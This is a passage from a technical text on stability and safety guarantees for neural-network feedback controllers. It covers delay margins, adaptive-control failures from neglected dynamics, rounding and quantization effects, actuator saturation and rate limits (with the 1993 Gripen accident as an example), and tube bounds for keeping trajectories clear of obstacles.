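Flight-control engineers set minimum margins partly to allow for such effects. According to a NASA technical bulletin, best practice for launch vehicles is to aim for a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of about 2) and a phase margin of 30° for the rigid vehicle with nominal parameters. Engineers then vary the parameters and run detailed nonlinear simulations. An aircraft course at Purdue University requires margins of 6 decibels and 45° in each axis. Its students also fly with a switch that can reverse the sign of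 the feedback, and in the pitch axis they must keep margins of at least 1 decibel and 10° even with the destabilizing sign.

A calculated stability margin depends on which components the analysis includes. The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008), a general specification for piloted aircraft that now applies only to older designs, counts sensors, signal computation, transmission lines and actuators as parts of the flight control system. A margin calculated for just the network and an ideal airframe leaves out most of these.

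Meeting the conventional gain and phase margins does not ensure that a loop will tolerate a particular delay. The undelayed scalar loop with k = 0.7 comfortably meets both, with the gain limits calculated earlier and a phase margin of 56°. But its crossover frequency is 0.62 radians per step, so its delay margin is only 1.6 steps, which agrees with the instability at two steps. A safety claim should therefore also give the delay margin in milliseconds.

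### Stability proofs that failed on neglected dynamics

By 1980, control theorists had proved stability for several adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters during operation. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, a number that determines how fast its response falls off at high frequencies. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. Their plant was

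y = [2 / (s + 1)] · [229 / (s² + 30 s + 229)] u.

The designer's model contains only the first factor, which has a time constant of one second. The second factor is about fifteen times as fast and heavily damped, so leaving it out looks reasonable. The controller applies u = k_y y + k_r r and adjusts k_y and k_r to make the plant behave like a reference model.

| Target r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
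|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | appears to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | settles for a long time with an error, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant lags by 180°, so feedback meant to correct an oscillation at that frequency reinforces it. The slow failures instead come from the controller's update rule, which changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the tracking error times a measured signal. A sinusoidal disturbance at the output adds the same sine wave to both, and the product of a sine wave with itself has a positive average, so the parameter drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

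In the first-order model, this drift is harmless because negative feedback of any strength is stable. The real plant becomes unstable when the size of k_y reaches about 17. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. A disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to destabilize the loop, so the controller would appear to work well in a short test.

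Researchers continued to disagree about how general the problem was. In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that such controllers were unusable in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. They also pointed out that nobody had included limits on bandwidth and phase margin in the adaptive designs. The milder 1985 version says that the algorithms are likely to fail if engineers implement them exactly as published. It adds that low-pass filters do not solve the problem, and recommends backup controllers.

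In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström blamed poor excitation more than the adaptation law. A constant target provides enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so the parameters could drift along a line of equally good values. He suggested monitoring the signals and, when they carry too little information, either adding a test signal or switching the adaptation off. Both sides then wrote a report together, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985). Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later presented a remedy in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that confines the adjustable parameters within a boundary. Their robustness proof covers linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure.

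A built-in gain limit is a stricter version of the same idea. The plant of Rohrs and colleagues, including the neglected factor, has a gain of 2. By the small-gain condition, a feedback network with a gain below 0.5 would keep the loop stable even if the network's weights changed during operation. But the simulations started with k_y = −0.65, whose magnitude already exceeds 0.5, so the limit would rule out the feedback the designers wanted.

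### Include delay in the proof

A proof can allow for neglected dynamics by describing them with an inequality. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, divide the plant into a known linear part and an unknown part Δ with input p and output q. They assume only that Δ satisfies an integral quadratic constraint,

r(0)ᵀ M r(0) + … + r(N)ᵀ M r(N) ≥ 0 for every N,

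where r is the output of a chosen filter that receives p and q, and M is a symmetric matrix. Unlike the incremental constraints used for RENs, this one concerns a single run. Without a filter, it can express a limit on the gain of Δ, just as the incremental version can express a Lipschitz bound.

The method is useful for delay because of the filter. For a command that arrives one step late, the unknown part is q(t) = u(t−1) − u(t). The gain from u to q is 2, which occurs when the command reverses sign at every step, but for a slow sine wave of frequency θ radians per step, q is at most θ times as large as u. A filter can include this frequency dependence in the constraint, so the proof has to allow for a large error only at high frequencies.

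The rest of the proof analyzes the plant and network together. A solver again searches for a matrix P and multipliers. P defines V, a quadratic function of the plant's and filter's states that can never exceed its starting value. Yin and colleagues also limit each neuron's input to an interval, within which an activation function such as tanh lies between two straight lines that are closer together when the interval is narrower. A second matrix condition ensures that every input stays in its interval as long as V is at most 1.

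The result is an ellipsoid of starting states from which the plant returns to its operating point for every permitted Δ. The theorem assumes Δ starts at rest. For a delay, this means no earlier command is still on its way to the actuator.

They applied the theorem to a simulated car travelling at 28 metres per second, with a steering network of two layers and 32 neurons per layer. The real steering angle could differ from the command by the output of an unknown linear system with a gain of up to 0.1. For the same car and network, adding constraints on the slopes of the activation functions made the ellipsoid's volume about 1.9 times as large, increasing the determinant they use to measure it from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶.

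The certificate covers steering that is up to 10 percent too strong or too weak, but it does not cover delayed steering. One step of delay, 20 milliseconds in the example, has an error gain of 2, twenty times the permitted 0.1. The error from an ordinary motor lag is also too large at high frequencies, where it approaches the full size of the command. The theorem can handle delay, but this would require a new constraint and a new calculation.

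Zenati and Aouf use the same kind of constraint for a different purpose. They start the neural loop and a trusted reference loop from the same state and bound the difference between their outputs, relative to the combined size of the two outputs. This bound also limits deviations before the plant settles, whereas a proof of convergence may allow a large swing during that time.

### Irregular sampling and missed deadlines

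A late command and a missed update are different problems. Suppose the scalar plant receives u = −0.7x without delay but the controller updates the command only every n steps and holds it in between. Over one such interval, the state changes by the factor 3.5 − 2.5 × 1.2ⁿ:

| Steps between updates | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.82 |
| 4 | −1.68 |

The loop therefore tolerates two missed updates in a row, in any pattern, but a constant delay of two steps destabilizes it. It also tolerates an occasional gap of four steps, because two normal updates afterwards reduce the state by a factor of four. In the meantime, the state may still deviate too far for a machine near a physical limit.

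Reusing commands also weakens the small-gain argument, which relied on a fixed delay having a gain of one. If one command can act for up to n steps, the gain of this part of the loop can reach √n. For n = 2, the proof requires the added network's gain to be below 0.35 instead of 0.5.

Some controllers deliberately skip updates to save communication. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of Yin and colleagues to these controllers. In its event-triggered scheme, the system compares the current state with the last one it sent to the network, and sends a new one when the difference grows too large relative to the distance from the operating point. In its self-triggered scheme, the system calculates when the next update is due, so it does not need to monitor the state in between.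 The stability conditions yield both the triggering settings and an ellipsoid of safe starting states, so a designer can see how fewer updates affect the certified region. The paper illustrates the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

These guarantees assume that an update happens whenever the rule requires one. An overloaded processor skips updates regardless of the state, so a claim about missed deadlines needs a separate limit on how many can be missed in a row.

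### Delay measurements from 2026

In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, Alves Neto (2026) finds that most methods rely on measured performance and offer no formal guarantee of closed-loop stability. Common ways to handle delay include giving the policy its own recent commands as inputs and varying the delay during training.

Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured the delay on a $300 four-legged robot by sending sine-wave commands to a servo and comparing them with its measured position. The delay was a constant 76 milliseconds from 1 to 6 hertz, compared with less than 5 milliseconds for the motors of expensive research robots. In the example loop with 45° of phase margin at 10 radians per second, this delay would reduce the margin to about 1.5°.

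They trained several policies with this delay in the simulator and then added more delay to the joint measurements. With an extra 320 milliseconds, a recurrent policy (an LSTM) kept a rhythm of 5.3 hertz and an amplitude of 0.49. The amplitude of a policy without memory fell to 0.16.

Weddington and colleagues replayed observations to the policies, so the policies' commands did not affect what they observed next. The result therefore does not show that a feedback loop tolerates almost 400 milliseconds of delay. On the real robot, the recurrent policy did not use joint measurements. Only 6 of its 60 inputs came from real sensors, which measured the body's rotation and the direction of gravity, and a learned servo model supplied the joint positions. The robot walked in all the commanded directions, largely because the network generated the rhythm internally. Delay in joint measurements cannot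 destabilize a controller that does not use them, but such a controller also cannot correct a joint that fails to follow its command.

Truong, Nguyen and Doan (2026), in *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems*, tested delay with the loop closed. Their policy balances a pendulum on a board that tilts to steer a marble through a maze. It issues a command every 5 milliseconds and receives its three previous commands as inputs. The table gives the success rates in simulation, from 500 runs per condition:

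| Board motion | 5 ms delay | 10 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Two axes, up to 30° per second | 95.8% | 85.6% |
| Two axes, up to 45° per second | 92.0% | 81.6% |
| Two axes, up to 60° per second | 85.8% | 71.8% |

The extra 5 milliseconds reduced performance by about one percentage point on a still board and 14 points under the fastest motion. A delay test without disturbances would not have revealed most of this loss. Both delays were within the range used in training, so the results do not show what happens beyond 10 milliseconds.

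On the hardware, the delay was about 5 milliseconds and the board moved at no more than 33° per second. The pendulum stayed within 10° of upright for 99.5 percent of the time in a 338-second recording.

### From the proved function to the executed code

A network certificate usually applies to a function of real numbers, but the machine runs a program that approximates that function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which a computer evaluates as 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on two processors.

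Floating-point errors can invalidate a certificate. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents a search for inputs that disprove a verifier's robustness claims and applies it to a pretrained network. The paper also presents networks constructed so that they cause another type of verifier to return wrong results.

Lipschitz certificates have failed in the same way. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network that multiplies its input x by a tiny number and outputs the result and its negative. The network's decision changes when x changes sign. An existing certifier rounded the Lipschitz bound to zero and so certified every decision against disturbances of any size. The paper's own formally verified certifier calculated a safe bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

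Those failures concern classification, where a tiny error can reverse a decision. In a control loop, rounding mostly acts as a small disturbance. If the program's output is always within ε of the exact network's, the guarantee becomes

|output difference| ≤ γ |input difference| + 2ε.

Like a constant model error, the term 2ε allows only practical stability. In single or double precision, ε is usually far smaller than sensor noise.

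Quantization, which stores numbers with few digits to save memory and time, can produce much larger errors. Suppose the scalar controller u = −0.7x can issue commands only in multiples of 0.1. The rounding error is at most 0.05 and the loop has a gain of 2, so the state ends up within 0.1 of zero. It generally cannot settle at zero, because any state smaller than about 0.07 produces a zero command and then grows by 20 percent per step. The quantized controller also has no finite Lipschitz bound, since its output jumps by 0.1 at each rounding threshold.

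Rounding the weights can also break the built-in bound. A layer that rotates its two inputs by 45° has weights of ±0.7071 and a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1. Rounding to the nearest 1/8 changes the weights to ±0.75 and raises the bound to 1.06. Six such layers in a row, without activation functions, have a bound of 1.42. The designer should therefore recalculate the bound from the weights on the device.

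Stopping a REN's equilibrium calculation early can destabilize a loop. Suppose a single neuron has w = max(0, 0.9w + x) and the command is u = −0.03w. For positive x, the exact solution is w = 10x, which gives u = −0.3x and a stable loop. Starting from w = 0, ten repetitions of the calculation reach only w = 6.5x. The command is then −0.195x, just short of the 0.2x needed for stability, and the state grows by about half a percent per step. An eleventh repetition makes the loop stable. The remaining error after ten repetitions is nine times the last change in w, so the size of that change is a poor guide to accuracy.

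Starting each calculation from the previous solution usually reduces the error, but the remaining error carries over from one step to the next and becomes part of the loop's dynamics. Running a fixed number of iterations makes the computing time predictable but not the accuracy, while iterating to a fixed accuracy can cause missed deadlines. Alves Neto advises keeping the computing time well below the sampling period. A designer can avoid iterating by making the matrix D strictly lower triangular, so that each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the program can compute them in order.

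## Account for actuator limits

Even if the computer issues the command in the proof, the actuator may not deliver it. Saturation limits the size of the input that reaches the plant, and a rate limit restricts how fast that input can change. For example, a hydraulic ram can turn an aircraft's control surface only so many degrees per second. A network's certificate covers neither limit, yet for an unstable plant these limits determine the states from which any controller can still recover.

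### The recoverable range

Suppose the actuator of the scalar plant can deliver at most 1 in either direction:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + sat(c(t)) + w(t)

Here sat(c) equals the command c between −1 and 1, and the nearer limit outside that range. From a positive state x without disturbance, the strongest correction makes the next state 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. At exactly 5, the strongest correction keeps the state constant. From 5.1, the state reaches at least 5.6 after ten steps whatever the controller does, and it keeps growing.

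A persistent disturbance uses up part of the effort. If w can be as large as 0.4 at every step, only 0.6 is left in the worst case, and the recoverable range shrinks to 3. For a plant coefficient a, an actuator limit U and a disturbance limit D, the range is

(U − D) / (a − 1).

A small model error changes this range noticeably. If the coefficient is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the range falls from 5 to 4 without disturbance, and from 3 to 2.4 with it.

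The formula does not include the controller. Without disturbance, the feedback c = −kx returns every state below 5 in size to rest for any k between 0.2 and 2.2, and no network can bring back a state outside that range. This plant therefore cannot be globally stable. It also cannot have finite gain for every disturbance signal, because a single disturbance of 6 takes the resting plant to a state of 6, from which it never returns. A correct stability claim has to limit both the starting states and the disturbances.

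*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) argues that a control loop with an unstable component is only locally stable when its actuator is limited in magnitude or rate. An unstable linear plant has a direction in which its state grows by itself, and past some boundary in that direction, an actuator of limited strength can no longer stop the growth. A plant that is stable by itself has no such boundary, because a bounded input cannot drive its state to infinity.

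Saturation can also invalidate a contraction claim inside the recoverable range. With c = −0.7x and no limit, the gap between two runs halves at every step. With the limit, runs from 4.8 and 4.9 both start with the actuator at −1, so feedback doesn't bring them together. Their gap grows from 0.1 to about 2.1 before it shrinks. Both runs still return to zero, but the rate and overshoot in the original certificate are wrong.

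A controller designed never to reach the actuator limit can perform worse than one that does reach it. Calafiore and El Ghaoui consider the plant x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) + u(t) with the same actuator and starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1. A linear controller that stays within the limit for all these states can respond to the first measurement with a slope of at most 1, so the average squared state after one step is at least 1/12. The saturating controller u = −sat(1.5x), which needs only two neurons, reduces that average to 1/36.

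### Commanded and applied inputs

A proof that assumes a controller's full output no longer applies when that output is clipped. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of stability guarantees, lists what a certificate should include about the actuator: its magnitude and rate limits, how long it may stay saturated, and whether the guarantee applies to the commanded or the applied input.

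This distinction matters for controllers that act on innovations, because their internal model needs an input to make its prediction. For example, suppose the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) + w(t) is controlled using an exact model and a network that multiplies each innovation by −2. Without an actuator limit, this loop is stable. Now suppose the actuator saturates at 1 while the model still receives the command, and a disturbance moves the state to −1.5. The network commands 3, the actuator delivers 1, and the missing 2 enters the next innovation as if it were a new disturbance. The network's next commands are 4, 6, 10 and 18, so the actuator stays at its limit and the state settles at 2 instead of zero.

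In this loop, saturation acts as model mismatch. The part of the command that the actuator fails to deliver can be almost as large as the whole command, so the mismatch has a gain of 1. The small-gain argument therefore works only for a network with a gain below 1.

If the model receives the applied input instead, this mismatch disappears. The innovation after the first step is zero, so the command returns to zero and the state decays. The controller can either measure the applied input or clip the command before sending it to both the actuator and the model. If it clips at 1 but the real limit is 0.8, an error of up to 0.2 remains and acts as a bounded disturbance.

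For an unstable plant, the state can become unrecoverable even when the network is stable and every innovation is correct, because the base controller and the network share one actuator. Suppose the plant has coefficient 1.2 and the command is −0.7x + v, where v is the network's output. A disturbance moves the state to 2, well inside the recoverable range, and the network responds with v = 5, then 4.5, decaying by 10 percent per step. Without an actuator limit, the state would swing widely and come back. With the limit, the network's output outweighs the base controller's term, so the actuator pushes the wrong way at full strength and the state goes from 2 to 3.4 to 5.08, which is outside the recoverable range.

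A built-in limit on the size of v prevents this. If |v| never reaches 2.5, the base controller's command outweighs v near the edge of the range, and no run that starts below 5 leaves the range. With disturbances of up to 0.4, the limit on v falls to 1.1 and the range shrinks to 3. A last layer with a bounded activation function such as tanh provides such a limit, but a Lipschitz bound alone does not, because the output can still grow with the input.

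### Certify a region of attraction

A proof can represent saturation with an inequality, just as it can an activation function. For commands of every size, the only such bound is that sat(c) lies between 0 and c. That bound also covers an actuator that delivers nothing, so it can't be used to prove that an unstable plant is stabilized. But if commands stay below 3.5 in size, sat(c) lies between c/3.5 and c. With c = −0.7x, the plant then multiplies the state by a factor between 0.5 and 1 at each step. The factor is strictly below 1 for every state below 5 in size, so the local bound gives the exact region of attraction.

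When a system has several states, the computed region is usually smaller than the true one. For example, the ellipsoid that Yin and colleagues certify may differ considerably in shape from the true region. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) compared methods on an example without actuator limits. Training the controller and the certificate together gave a certified region with 78.1 times the volume of one obtained from matrix inequalities, but only 1.16 times the size of one obtained by training the certificate alone. Most of the difference therefore came from the method of proof, not the controller.

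*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) replaces the ellipsoid with sets defined by polynomials. It starts from a small region where a linear approximation gives a certificate, then alternates between two optimization problems that can enlarge the region but never shrink it. The method also applies to RENs if the analyst adds the network's state to the plant's. The region then covers both states, so whether the plant recovers can depend on the network's state as well as its own.

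A related paper, *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), adds the actuator limit to the network as two extra neurons. With ReLU(z) = max(0, z),

sat(c) = ReLU(c + 1) − ReLU(c − 1) − 1.

The example plant has an unstable part, x₂(t+1) = 1.05 x₂(t) + 0.1 sat(u(t)). No controller can bring x₂ back once it goes beyond 2. The network had two layers of five neurons and imitated a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at each step. The certified region was smaller than the set of states where the predictive controller can find a plan, but it included some states outside that set.

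### Build the limit into the policy

If the network's output can never exceed the actuator's limit, the commanded and applied inputs are the same. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) compares such a controller with a conventional one. The conventional controller saturated for 14.5 percent of the run, which invalidated its stability analysis. The bounded controller's command never exceeded 0.95, so its analysis applied throughout.

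In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) go further by constructing the controller and its proof together in four steps.

1. They fit a model to recorded data, assuming that the plant's equations are a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients.
2. They define the controller as b · tanh(N(x) − N(0)), where N is a network and b is the largest permitted command. The output is always within the limit and is zero at the operating point.
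3. They train N together with a second network V, which should be positive away from the operating point and decrease along every run. A search for states that violate these conditions supplies additional training data.
4. A solver then checks the conditions over a whole box of states except for a small ball around the operating point, where its arithmetic is too coarse. Inside the ball, they use a linear approximation with a bound on its error.

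One example is an electromagnet that holds an iron ball across an air gap of 7 millimetres, a system that is unstable without feedback. The steady voltage is about 2.8, and the controller may change it by at most 2 in either direction. The box allows the gap to vary by 1.5 millimetres. With the box scaled to extend from −1 to 1, the solver verified the conditions outside a radius of 0.04 around the equilibrium. The linear analysis was valid up to a radius of 0.0617, so the two parts of the proof overlap. In a simulation that started with a gap of 8 millimetres, the gap settled at 7.

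The certified region of attraction is a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box, rather than the whole box, because a run from a corner could leave the box before V has fallen far. Hu and colleagues conclude that the true region is larger than the certified one because V also decreases at many states outside it. This is plausible, but a run could still pass from those states to others where V increases. The example used 50 noise-free samples, and the paper reports no hardware test. The certificate also depends on the power supply. A supply limited to 4.5 volts would clip commands that the controller's design permits, which go up to about 4.8 volts.

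A smooth limit leaves some of the actuator's strength unused. For the scalar plant, c = −sat(0.3x) recovers states up to 5, but c = −tanh(0.3x) recovers them only up to about 4.3, because tanh approaches full effort too slowly. Clipping during training is not a substitute for a built-in limit because, as Calafiore and El Ghaoui caution, it constrains only the sampled commands and proves nothing about other states.

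### Anti-windup and reference governors

A controller with memory can keep reacting to an error after the actuator has reached its limit, which engineers call windup. Suppose a controller adds half the current error to its command at each step and the actuator's limit is 1. After 20 steps with an error of 1, the command has risen from 0 to 10. If the error then changes to −1, the command takes 18 steps to return to the limit, and the actuator pushes the wrong way throughout.

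Anti-windup corrects the controller's memory during saturation. A common form, back-calculation, subtracts a fraction of the amount by which the previous step's command exceeded the actuator limit. With a fraction of one half, the command in this example never exceeds 2, and it returns to the limit one step after the error reverses. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) notes that this correction can leave an offset if the controller's integral gain is zero, because nothing then drives the corrected memory back to zero after saturation.

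The runaway commands in the innovations example are also windup, and giving the model the input that the actuator applied is a form of anti-windup. This correction becomes part of the loop, so the stability proof has to include it. It cannot enlarge the recoverable range, which depends only on the plant, the actuator and the disturbances.

A reference governor acts earlier, on the target. It predicts the commands that a requested target would cause and, if they would exceed the limit, passes on a smaller target. Suppose the scalar plant follows a target r with the command c = −0.2r − 0.7(x − r), where the first term holds the plant at r and the second corrects deviations. Disturbances of up to 0.4 move the state at most 0.8 from the target, so the command can reach a magnitude of 0.2r + 0.56. Keeping this at or below 1 requires a target of at most 2.2. The state then never exceeds 3, the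 edge of the recoverable range.

A governor makes the machine respond more slowly or reject some commands. It also does not protect against a disturbance larger than the design assumed. Stein asks for both limits on operator commands and a check that the worst external disturbance cannot push the loop out of its region of attraction.

### Rate limits add lag as demand grows

A slow actuator shrinks the recoverable range even if its maximum effort is unchanged. The table applies to the scalar plant without disturbance, with an actuator that starts at zero:

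| Steps from zero to full effort | Recoverable range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 |

The actuator's starting position also matters. If the actuator needs ten steps to go from zero to full effort and is at +1 when the state is zero, the plant can't be recovered, because the state passes 5 within five steps, before the actuator gets back to zero. A region of attraction for a rate-limited plant therefore has to include the actuator's position as a state variable.

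In an oscillating loop, a rate limit adds lag. A sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω requires a top speed of Aω. If this is well above the actuator's limit R, the actuator moves at full speed all the time, first one way and then the other, and traces a triangle wave. It reverses only when it meets the command, by which time the command has passed its peak. The lag is

φ = arccos(πR / (2Aω)),

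which holds when Aω is more than about 1.9 times R.

| Demanded speed ÷ limit | Lag | Remaining amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% |
| 2 | 38° | 64% |
| 3 | 58° | 42% |
| 5 | 72° | 25% |

A loop with a phase margin of 45° therefore has almost none left when the demanded rate is twice the limit. A test with small movements reveals an ordinary delay, which causes the same lag at every amplitude, but it can miss a rate limit, which adds no lag until the demand exceeds it. Above the limit, a larger oscillation causes more lag, which can make the oscillation grow further. The limit also reduces the amplitude of the actuator's motion, which is harmful when the plant is unstable, because an unstable plant needs a minimum amount of feedback.

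Stein suggests thinking of a rate limit as a loss of usable bandwidth for large signals. For an unstable plant that grows at rate p, with feedback that works up to a frequency Ω, the Bode sensitivity integral implies that the loop must amplify disturbances at some frequency by at least

exp(πp / Ω).

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, for which p = 6 and Ω = 40 radians per second give a factor of 1.6. Halving the bandwidth would raise the factor to 2.6, and halving it again would raise it to 6.6. With a more realistic performance requirement, Stein's minimum for the X-29 was 1.75, and the best phase margin he could obtain was 35°, below the required 45°. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. In his simulation with rate limits, the aircraft responded normally to small steps in the pilot's command but diverged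 when a step was even slightly above a certain size.

Pilots call such a sudden change a cliff. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, from the National Academies Press, describes a flight test of an F-14 with a backup control system that cut the tail surfaces' maximum speed from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The crew approached a tanker aircraft in stages and found the handling good up to about 5 feet from the refuelling basket, so they had no warning before the aircraft began to oscillate violently at contact. In a later test with a similar event, the pilot's inputs tripled in the last seconds, as the task changed from holding formation to hitting the basket.

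### The Gripen accident of 1993

On 8 August 1993, a JAS 39 Gripen crashed during a display over central Stockholm. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer has to move its control surfaces constantly to keep it flying. The official investigation report, *Rapport ML 1993:3* (Statens haverikommission, 1993), found no technical fault that contributed to the crash.

The pilot was leaving a slow, steep left turn and briefly moved the stick to the right. He had used almost the same movement in rehearsal. This time, an automatic trim function had switched off at the high angle of attack, leaving the stick 2° to the right of centre, so the movement took it to its maximum deflection. The aircraft rolled much faster than in rehearsal. As the pilot corrected, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the delay between stick and response grew in both roll and pitch. His corrections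 then reinforced the motion. The stabilizing system also needed to move these surfaces, and the combined demand exceeded what they could deliver. About 2.5 seconds after the roll began, the aircraft was out of control. A warning appeared too late for him to act. He ejected unhurt, and about fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, mostly minor.

Statens haverikommission attributed the accident to an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot issue commands faster than the surfaces could follow. The developers knew that the aircraft could pitch up out of control. They considered the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would fly in a way that used it up, and they left the behaviour out of the pilots' manual. They had studied rate limits thoroughly for landing, but not for the whole range of permitted flight. The pilot had also exceeded the display's 20° limit on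 angle of attack, averaging 21.7°, but later simulations showed that the aircraft could go out of control well below 20°.

The pilot and the stabilizing system competed for the same surfaces, just as the network and the base controller compete for one actuator in the scalar example. Saab's fix resembled a reference governor. The new software contained 11 filters that limited the effect of stick movements when the surfaces approached their maximum speed, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

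## Turn stability bounds into safety limits

A control system can respect its actuator limits and settle at its target but still hit something on the way. Stability means that trajectories stay bounded or converge, whereas safety means that the state never leaves the safe set, which is the set of states where no specified harm or limit violation occurs.

With feedback strength k = 1.7, the scalar plant follows x(t+1) = −0.5 x(t), which is contracting with rate 0.5 and no overshoot. From x = 1, the next state is −0.5, so this stable loop would hit a wall at −0.4 on the first step.

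A loop can also be safe without settling. Suppose the actuator of the same plant has only two settings, −0.5 when x is zero or positive and +0.5 when x is negative, and disturbances are at most 0.3. If the state starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range (at the upper edge, the highest possible next state is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1). The state keeps changing, as room temperature does under a thermostat, but it never crosses the limits of a machine that is safe between −1 and 1.

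The system must also be able to stay within its limits in the future. A car ten metres from a wall and moving towards it at 30 metres per second has not crashed yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. Schoellig and colleagues therefore base safety on sets that the state can remain in forever. They also describe a weaker definition of safety, common in reinforcement learning, that only limits the expected cost of violations. If a crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per run, one run in a hundred may end in a crash.

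### How far the machine can stray from its plan

A contraction certificate for the closed loop bounds how far the real trajectory can be from the planned one if the certificate includes numerical constants. Suppose the planned trajectory is a run of the undisturbed loop, and the real one starts at a distance e₀ from it. At every step, model error and outside disturbances together shift the real state by at most d.

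1. Without any pushes, the distance between the two runs at time t would be at most βαᵗe₀, by the definition of contraction.
2. Each push shifts the state by at most d, and s steps later the effect of that shift is at most βαˢd.
3. Adding up the effects of all pushes before time t gives at most βd(1 + α + … + αᵗ⁻¹), which is always below βd/(1 − α).

The distance from the plan therefore satisfies

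|x(t) − x*(t)| ≤ βαᵗe₀ + βd/(1 − α),

where x* is the planned trajectory. Take β = 5, α = 0.9, an initial error of 0.2 metres and d = 0.02 metres per step. The first term starts at 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 metre and fades, and the second is 5 × 0.02/0.1 = 1.0 metre. The machine always stays within 2.0 metres of its plan.

This limit is valid but twice as large as necessary. The sum in step 3 is exactly βd(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), so the effect of the pushes builds up only as the effect of the initial error fades. In the example, the total is 0.9ᵗ + (1 − 0.9ᵗ), or 1.0 metre at every step. In general, the sharper limit is the larger of the two terms rather than their sum.

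The result depends heavily on both constants. With the same initial error and pushes, the simple formula gives:

| Overshoot β | Rate α | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 m |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 m |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.0 m |
| 5 | 0.95 | 3.0 m |
| 5 | 0.99 | 11.0 m |

All five loops are provably contracting, but the last would be useless in a warehouse aisle. Overshoot is common when the state includes speed as well as position. In the stable system x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.9 x₂(t), an initial error of 1 in x₂ alone causes an error in x₁ that peaks at about 3.9 before decaying. Because errors in speed can grow into larger errors in position, e₀ and d must include them, measured in the certificate's norm.

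### Keep the plan clear of obstacles

The planner enlarges every obstacle by this limit. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide drives down the middle of a corridor. Its planned centre line must stay 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 metres from each wall, so the corridor must be at least 4.6 metres wide, or 2.6 metres with the sharper limit. The planner must also add to the margin the distance the robot can move between time steps and any error in the map.

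*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) applies this rule to robots that estimate their state from camera images. A plan is acceptable only if the whole tube of possible positions around it stays in the safe set and in the region where the error bounds hold. Estimation errors widen this tube because the controller reacts to the estimate, not the true state. Barbara and colleagues derive a limit of the same form for their observer, with a term for the initial error that fades over time and a term proportional to the disturbance.

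Such tubes tend to be wide. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) simulated four benchmark systems, and the tracking errors stayed inside the precomputed tubes. The tubes were larger than the errors because they allow for the worst possible disturbance.

A finite gain without a stated value supports no distance limit, because the gain could be 2 or 2,000. Even a stated gain can give a poor limit, because it relates the total size of the disturbance to the total size of the deviation. A disturbance of size d that lasts T steps has a total size of d√T, so a gain of γ only limits the deviation at any moment to γd√T, plus the term for the starting state. With γ = 10 and d = 0.02 metres, the disturbance's share of that limit is 2 metres after 100 steps and 20 metres after 10,000. A contraction certificate that omits β or α also supports no distance limit. For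 a loop with only the weaker tube property, the designer needs the values of κ and c.

### Invariant sets and barrier functions

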